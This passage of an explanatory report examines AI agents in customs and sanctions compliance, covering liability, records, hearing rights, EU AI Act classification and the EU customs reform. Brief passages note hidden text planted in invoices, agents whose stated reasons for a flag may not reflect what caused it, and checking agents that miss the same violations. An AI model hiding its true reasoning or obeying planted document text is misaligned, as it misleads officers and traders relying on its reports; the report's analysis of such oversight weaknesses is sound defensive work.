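The case is harder when a broker rents an agent from an unlicensed vendor. A broker that reviews each entry and decides what goes on it has a good argument that the vendor only supplied a tool, but the argument is much weaker if the broker files the agent's entries without reading them. An agent that corrects declarations would probably raise the same problem, while one that only points out discrepancies is further from deciding what the entry contains.

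The ruling concerns who does the work, not how accurate the work is, so an unlicensed company can break the law even if its agent is excellent. A licensed broker can comply with the licensing rule while using a poor agent, but licensing does give CBP a party in the United States that it can penalise. CBP often lacks such a party when the platform is foreign.

### How do the EU and Britain differ?

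Under the EU's customs code of 2013, whoever lodges a declaration is responsible for its accuracy. A customs representative, the European counterpart of a broker, takes on the same obligation when it lodges one for a client. Who owes the duty depends on the kind of representation:

- A direct representative acts in the client's name, so the client is the declarant and normally owes the duty.
- An indirect representative acts in its own name on the client's behalf, so both of them owe it.

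If an indirect representative's AI agent undervalues a shipment of pumps and the importer goes bankrupt, the representative may have to pay the missing duty itself. Britain divides liability in a similar way. The EU's 2013 customs code leaves penalties to each member country, so the same wrong tariff code can bring a heavier penalty in one country than in another.

Sanctions law differs more across jurisdictions. The United States imposes strict civil liability, and Britain has done so since June 2022. EU sanctions rules generally protect a company that didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking them. If the Ohio company were in Germany and had broken only EU sanctions, proof of careful screening could be a complete defence, whereas in the United States or Britain it could only reduce the penalty.

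### Why the vendor may pay little

A contract with the vendor can't relieve the importer of its duty to the government. It can only determine whether the vendor reimburses the importer. Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees for a set period, often a year, and exclude lost profits. Many also require the customer to check the results.

Suppose the importer pays $6,000 a year for the agent, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. CBP imposes the maximum negligence penalty of $37,200, and the importer spends $15,000 on lawyers. Even if the importer wins its claim against the vendor, it recovers only $6,000 of the $52,200 in penalty and legal fees. It can't reasonably claim the $18,600 in missing duty, since it would have owed that anyway.

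Thomson Reuters' *AI and reasonable care in trade compliance*, which promotes the company's own software, says, "The professional handles judgment and accountability." Vendors can fairly defend this division because the customer chooses the documents and decides how much to review, and a $6,000 fee is too small to cover liability for millions of dollars in trade. But the customer usually can't inspect the model, and the vendor may replace it without asking.

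A fairer contract would make the vendor pay for failures that only it can prevent, such as an outdated sanctions list or a search that failed without reporting an error, and leave the user responsible for judgements about the goods. A large carrier may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small importer will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract. The importer also has no contract with the model's developer, so it would normally have to claim against the vendor, which could then try to recover the money from the developer.

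### Records that can prove care

Since an importer accused of negligence has to prove that it was careful, it needs to be able to reconstruct what the agent did.

| Record | What it can help prove |
|---|---|
| The original files and the text the agent received | Whether the agent saw every page |
| The model version, instructions and settings | Which system produced the result |
| Each search, its results and the date of the sanctions list | Whether the checks ran on current data |
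| The agent's answer and the source of each fact | What the reviewer could have verified |
| Each override, with the person's name and reason | Whether someone made a considered decision |
| Test results from before and after each model change | Whether the company had grounds to trust the agent |

The importer should save the agent's answer, because the vendor may have retired the model by the time CBP asks. Even the same model may give a different answer if it is run again.

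Importers and brokers must keep customs records for five years, and since March 2025 OFAC has required sanctions records to be kept for ten. A company that rents its agent therefore needs the right to export the agent's logs, or it could lose its evidence when it changes vendors.

The records can also help the government. If the agent flagged a Chinese origin and an employee dismissed the flag without giving a reason, the log gives CBP better evidence of gross negligence. But deleting such records is dangerous, because the guidelines treat withholding evidence as a reason for a higher penalty, and concealing or destroying import papers to suppress evidence of fraud is a crime. A company is better off investigating the flag while it can still correct the declaration.

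## What new problems do customs authorities and regulators face?

A customs authority that runs a monitoring agent has to give traders reasons for decisions against them, and often has to hear the trader's side first, even if software found the problem. But an explanation detailed enough for an honest trader to answer may also help smugglers. When an authority supervises private agents, brokers may send it more reports than it can read, old decisions may be impossible to reproduce, and its own agent may miss the same violations as the brokers' agents.

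### Reasons and hearings in the EU

The EU adopted a new customs code in September 2026. Under the text in the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), a customs authority that plans an adverse decision must first tell the trader the grounds and allow time for a reply. The final decision must also state its grounds and mention the right of appeal. These requirements cover both decisions that a trader applied for and decisions that customs takes on its own initiative, such as a demand for unpaid duty.

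Suppose a German company had bought the pumps, and the customs agent concluded that they came from China. A notice reading "false origin, risk score 87" would give the importer no evidence to dispute. If the notice cited the line of the packing list that gives China as the origin, the importer could ask for the factory's production records or show that the line was a typing error.

The EU's Court of Justice applied the right to be heard to customs decisions before such agents existed. In *Sopropé* (2008), Portuguese customs had demanded duty from a shoe importer over false proofs of origin. The court held that the importer had to have a real chance to respond first, and accepted 8 to 15 days as enough in principle. In *Kamino* (2014), Dutch customs had changed the product code for garden pavilions without hearing the brokers. The court found that this breached the brokers' right to be heard,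 but held that national courts should cancel such a demand only if a hearing could have led to a different result. An authority that skips the hearing may therefore still keep the duty if its agent chose the right code.

The new code also lets customs skip the hearing in several situations, including when:

- a hearing would harm a fraud investigation;
- a threat to safety, health or the environment requires it;
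- customs tells a carrier not to load the goods;
- a threat to the financial interests of the EU or a member country requires it.

The last exception seems to be new. Many false declarations threaten public revenue, so a broad reading of the exception would leave little of the right to be heard. It applies only where the nature or level of the threat requires it, but courts haven't yet had a chance to decide what that means.

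These rights probably don't help a trader whose shipment customs has only chosen to inspect. The code treats that choice as a separate "control decision", and hearing the trader before the inspection would give a smuggler time to move the goods. A false alarm can therefore keep an importer's goods in storage for days without leading to any decision that the importer could usefully contest.

### Reasons and deadlines in the United States

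American customs law protects importers mainly through deadlines. Once an importer presents goods for examination, CBP has five working days to release or detain them. If it detains them, it has another five working days to send a notice stating the specific reason, the expected length of the detention, the tests or inquiries it plans, and any information the importer could supply to speed up the decision. A risk score alone would probably not count as a specific reason.

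If CBP hasn't decided within 30 days whether the goods may enter, the law generally treats the delay as a refusal. The importer can then file a protest and, if CBP doesn't answer within another 30 days, sue in the Court of International Trade. Different rules apply when another agency decides whether the goods may enter. Before imposing a penalty for a false declaration, CBP normally has to notify the importer and consider its reply.

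Importers have weaker constitutional protection than people who lose a welfare benefit. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about rejected tea, the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. But due process still limits CBP's use of secret evidence. In *Royal Brush* (2023), CBP had concluded that an importer's pencils came from China through the Philippines, relying partly on confidential information that it blacked out in the importer's copy. A federal appeals court held that this violated the importer's right to due process, and that the government could have protected the information by restricting who saw it.

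That investigation didn't depend on a language model, but the reasoning should also apply to one that does. If CBP's AI agent concluded from a private company's database that a Vietnamese factory was too small to make 240 pumps, the importer would have a strong argument for seeing the figures it used.

### May software decide alone?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The rule may therefore still apply to a customs authority whose officers approve whatever the agent recommends. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that the person affected can demand an understandable explanation of how the software used their data, and that providing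 a complicated formula isn't enough.

These rights may help a sole trader but not a company, because the GDPR protects only individuals. EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards. The new customs code lets authorities restrict people's data rights where necessary to protect risk analysis, although according to its recitals (its explanatory introduction), each restriction should be justified and temporary.

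The customs code allows software to decide whether a shipment is risky, with or without a person assessing the result, but the customs authority is still responsible. According to the recitals, a measure counts as the authority's own even if the authority's only involvement is an electronic message through the EU's planned data system.

The United States has no general ban on automated customs decisions. In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. An agent counts as high-impact if its output is the principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. One that refuses shipments should qualify, while one that summarises invoices for an officer may not. The memo binds agencies, but an importer probably couldn't sue to enforce it.

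### How much should customs disclose?

Traders need to know why customs stopped their goods, but an explanation that reveals general rules helps smugglers more than one that gives only facts about the shipment. Suppose customs announced that it inspects pumps worth more than $70,000 if the seller is less than six months old. The shell company in the earlier example could wait two months or split its $74,400 order in half.

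Customs authorities have good reasons to publish such rules anyway. Honest importers could correct their documents before shipping, and outsiders could notice a rule that unfairly singles out small or new companies. Secrecy also protects the rules less than it seems, since a smuggler who sends enough shipments can work out which kinds customs stops. Customs can reply that a smuggler who learns this way loses time and goods, whereas every smuggler could read a published rule immediately and lose nothing.

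SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government records to find possible benefit and tax fraud. The state kept its risk model secret, partly because people could adapt their behaviour if they knew how it worked. In 2020, a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because it was not transparent or verifiable enough.

*Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Court of Justice case about screening airline passengers, offers a compromise. Authorities don't have to show passengers the screening criteria during the administrative procedure, but passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to sue. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment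 criteria without human review.

The case concerned personal data, so its rules don't automatically apply to cargo, but the same compromise would work well in customs. For the pumps, customs could disclose the line that gives China as the origin and the address that the seller shares with two other exporters, but keep its general thresholds secret. If a fact would expose an informer or another company's prices, customs could show it only to the importer's lawyer.

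The reason a language model agent gives for flagging a shipment may not be what led to the flag. An officer should therefore confirm the stated facts in the documents and decide whether they justify the measure. If the officer finds no fact that justifies it, the flag may still be worth an inspection, but it shouldn't be enough to refuse the goods.

### How does the EU AI Act classify customs agents?

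Most customs AI agents probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, which carries the Act's main duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, including several in law enforcement. But according to recital 59, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 59 High-risk AI systems in law enforcement*, systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities "should not be classified as high-risk AI systems used by law enforcement authorities".

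The difficulty is that customs authorities in many EU countries also investigate crimes. The table shows how the Act would probably treat four uses.

| Use | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Checking an HS code to calculate duty | Not high-risk |
| Choosing containers for routine inspection | Not high-risk |
| Judging whether an invoice is reliable evidence in a smuggling prosecution | High-risk |
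| Predicting whether a company director will commit a crime | High-risk if used by law enforcement, and banned if based only on profiling |

One file can move from the first row to the third. An officer who finds a wrong country of origin may not know at first whether it is a mistake or a crime, and the agent reads the same documents either way. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which can change after the sale. A vendor might sell an agent for calculating duty, and the authority might later use it to prepare prosecutions. An authority that changes the purpose in this way can take on the provider's obligations under the Act.

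Several of the law-enforcement uses concern only natural persons, so an agent that assesses companies and goods is less likely to qualify. Under another recital, the ban on predicting crime by profiling doesn't cover tools that customs authorities use to predict where drugs or illegal goods are, for example from known trafficking routes.

Recital 59 doesn't settle the matter. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, explains that recitals aren't binding on their own, but that courts and authorities use them to interpret a law's articles. More detailed advice may come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a text for public consultation. Such guidelines can't change the Act, even in their final form.

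The exclusion is reasonable for small disputes over duty, since an importer can appeal and get the money back. But administrative errors can do serious harm. Michigan's false fraud findings, for example, came from an administrative agency. The AI Act treats systems that decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so a small importer who could lose a business over a false fraud accusation could get less protection from the Act than someone applying for a benefit.

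The duties don't apply yet even to AI customs agents in the high-risk category, because the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex.

### What the EU customs reform changes

The new code replaces customs declarations with data that traders send to a central system, the EU Customs Data Hub. The hub will replace at least 111 national and EU systems, according to Eunews (2026). Most of the dates below come from Mondaq's *The EU’s Largest Customs Overhaul in Decades is Almost Final* (2026), and the date the code entered into force comes from SGS's *EU Customs Reform*.

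| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 September 2026 | The code enters into force |
| September 2027 | Most provisions begin to apply |
| 1 July 2028 | The hub opens for e-commerce shipments |
| 1 March 2031 | Other traders may use it |
| 1 March 2034 | All importers must use it |

The code defines risk analysis as including the use of AI systems "where relevant". Software can produce a "risk signal", and the new EU Customs Authority in Lille, France, can recommend an inspection to a national authority. National officers must follow the recommendation or give compelling reasons for refusing. This should reduce the differences between countries that smugglers can exploit by choosing a lenient port, but it also makes it easier for officers to follow a recommendation than to refuse it.

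The code will also treat goods as released if customs hasn't selected them for a control within a set period, so that traders don't have to wait for an answer on every shipment. An agent that crashes or loses a file could therefore let goods through without reaching a verdict, unless ordinary software refers files without a result to an officer before the period ends.

Officers will report the results of their checks to the hub, which will give the EU Customs Authority much more data than any one country has. But if all 27 countries inspect the same kinds of shipment, a central model could learn a mistaken pattern that affects all of them.

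The reform also gives more responsibility to "Trust and Check" traders, private companies that must pass an audit and give customs access to their electronic systems. In return, they get fewer checks and may release their own goods on behalf of customs. Authorities can also let them carry out certain checks. If such a trader uses a monitoring agent for these checks, customs will depend partly on software that it didn't choose and doesn't run.

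### Too many reports from private agents

A company that fears a penalty for not reporting has a reason to report anything slightly suspicious, which is called defensive reporting. The new EU code requires customs to monitor whether companies with certain approvals can report any suspected fraud of which they knew or "should reasonably have been aware". A stored alert from an AI agent could be evidence that a company should have known, so the company may prefer to forward every alert.

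Language models make this cheaper. Suppose a company would pay $10,000 for each real violation that it failed to report. If an employee needs an hour to write a report, at a cost of $50, the company saves money by reporting any shipment with more than a 0.5% chance of a violation:

$50 ÷ $10,000 = 0.5%

If an agent writes the report for $1, the threshold drops to 0.01%. This assumes the authority discovers every unreported violation. If it discovers few, the company has less reason to report.

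Large numbers of unchecked reports can reduce the number of violations an authority finds. In the earlier example with one million declarations, the agent raised 58,500 alerts, 9,000 of them correct. Suppose that brokers' staff check the alerts first, passing on 90% of the correct ones and 2% of the false ones. The authority then receives 9,090 reports, of which 8,100 are about real violations. If it has time to investigate 5,000 of them, chosen at random, it finds about 4,455 violations. If the brokers forward all 58,500 alerts instead, the authority finds only about 769 violations in 5,000 investigations.

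A customs authority could rank the reports of suspected violations it receives by seriousness, but brokers who want to protect themselves may describe every case as serious. It could also have another language model read the reports, but that model might dismiss real violations along with false ones.

The evidence for defensive reporting comes from banking. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Előd Takáts (2011) showed mathematically that higher fines for failing to report can make banks report so much that investigators learn less from the reports. He suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. Banks have a much broader legal duty to report than customs brokers do, so customs authorities may not see the same excess. There seems to be no public figure for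 how many AI-written reports they receive.

A fee could discourage small brokers from reporting real violations. A better rule would require each report to identify the suspicious fact and the document that contains it, and to confirm that a named employee has read that document. The authority could then tell brokers how many of their reports proved useful.

The new EU code could also increase reports from outside the trade. It calls for letting consumers, businesses and others report illegal goods, and letting authorities use those reports to assess risk. A company could use a language model to write hundreds of plausible complaints about a competitor, so an authority shouldn't count many similar complaints as independent evidence.

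### Can anyone reproduce an old decision?

A regulator may want to know why a broker's agent cleared a shipment two years ago. The vendor may have replaced the model since then, and running the old documents through the new model would show only how the new model handles them.

A new version of an agent can have the same published accuracy as the old one and still decide many files differently. Suppose each version makes the right choice between clearing and flagging in 95% of files. They never disagree if they make the same mistakes, but if their mistakes are all in different files, they disagree in 10% of files, or 100,000 out of a million. A trader whose goods always cleared could then suddenly face a hold every week.

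Regulators seldom need to reproduce a decision exactly. They can usually find out whether it was justified from saved records like those described earlier and a new expert review. They need the old model mainly to investigate a pattern, such as whether it treated Vietnamese sellers more harshly than others.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) normally couldn't defend an unexplained decision by asking a newer AI model to justify it afterwards. Under the *Chenery* decisions of the 1940s, a US court generally judges an agency's action on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. This rule matters less in many disputes over product codes, because the Court of International Trade hears the evidence afresh and can decide the right code itself.

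Record-keeping periods may also be too short. Under the AI Act, users of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. But according to the recitals of the EU customs code, customs authorities may demand duty up to 10 years after receiving information about a shipment. A company that deleted its logs after six months could face a claim about a decision it can no longer explain.

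A regulator could require vendors to announce important updates in advance and test the old and new versions on a fixed set of files before release. It should keep some of those files secret so that vendors can't tune their agents to them. It should also check which decisions changed, since individual decisions may change even if average accuracy doesn't.

### When both checks fail together

Two checks are much better than one only if they fail on different shipments. Suppose a broker's agent and the customs authority's agent each miss 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is:

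0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

If both agents always miss the same violations, the share is 10%, and the second check catches nothing new. The table shows the result for 10,000 violations, assuming the broker stops everything its own agent catches.

| Share of the broker's misses that customs also misses | Violations that get past both |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 100 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 100% (always fail together) | 1,000 |

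The most obvious reason the two agents might fail in the same way is that they use the same model. They could also share purchased company data, an out-of-date sanctions list or a program that extracts text from PDFs. If that program drops the line about the pumps' lining, both agents will miss it even if they use different models.

Switching to another company's model may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models and found that, on one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. The research didn't involve customs files, so the 60% figure shouldn't be used in the calculation above. But the findings suggest that an authority shouldn't assume that two agents' errors are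 independent just because the agents come from different vendors.

Shared tools benefit customs authorities as well as importers, because a central system can give every country the same up-to-date warnings. The law firm Reed Smith says the EU Customs Authority will analyse risks centrally. National authorities would need fewer staff, particularly for work on risk, according to another document from the Council of the European Union. These savings are useful, but if countries dismiss the experts who could spot a mistake in the central system, the mistake will last longer and affect more ports.

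The new code allows some variety, since countries can develop their own applications that use the hub's data. It also calls for a design that avoids dependence on one vendor as far as possible. This makes it easier to replace a bad supplier, but doesn't ensure that two checks in use at the same time work differently.

Authorities can measure how often both agents miss the same violations by giving them the same test files. If each agent misses 100 of 1,000 planted violations and 60 of those are the same, the joint miss rate is 6%. Each agent's average score wouldn't show this overlap.

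### What auditors and international bodies propose

Public auditors have found problems that make monitoring agents harder to supervise, but none seems to have published a test of such an agent on real customs files. The European Court of Auditors warned in 2021 that EU countries applied customs controls too differently, and the EU's new customs code cites that report as a reason for central risk management. In 2025 the auditors found that simplified import procedures left the EU without enough protection against VAT fraud. Central software could help with both problems, but it will also need auditing. The code creates a Data Auditor within the EU Customs Authority but leaves its independent status and detailed tasks to later rules.

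The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in July 2025 that the agencies it reviewed listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. In April 2025, it testified that AI needs good data and skilled staff to help detect fraud. Data quality is a particular problem for Customs and Border Protection, whose enforcement records GAO has repeatedly found unreliable.

The World Customs Organization (WCO) mainly helps authorities learn from one another. WCO's *7th NCP Plenary Meeting* describes a collection of 91 technology projects from 55 members. Delegates at a meeting reported by the WCO (2026) endorsed an updated study of new technologies and gave advice on a tool that authorities can use to assess their own readiness for AI. A self-assessment may reveal missing skills or data, but an authority can easily overrate itself, and the tool doesn't measure how many violations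 an agent misses.

In 2025, the OECD proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents. If customs authorities used such a format, an authority that found hidden text in an invoice could warn others about the same template. Public versions of these reports would have to leave out details that help attackers.

The most important international rules on giving reasons and on random inspection are in the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017. It requires members to explain administrative customs decisions so that traders can appeal. It also requires them to concentrate controls on high-risk shipments as far as possible, and allows them to select others at random.

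| Measure | Where it is binding | Where it is only advice or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | US agencies' high-impact AI; high-risk AI in the EU from December 2027 | Recitals of the EU customs code, for the Data Hub |
| Incident reporting | Serious incidents with high-risk AI in the EU from December 2027 | OECD reporting format |
| Access to records | EU traders who want Trust and Check status | WCO self-assessment can identify missing records |
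| Random inspection | No international duty under the WTO agreement | The WTO agreement allows it |

The EU's binding rules on testing and incidents therefore apply mostly to high-risk AI systems, and recital 59 keeps many customs AI agents out of that category. A customs authority can still follow the rules voluntarily, or a national parliament can require it to. None of the rules in the table seems to require a customs authority to publish how many violations its agent misses.
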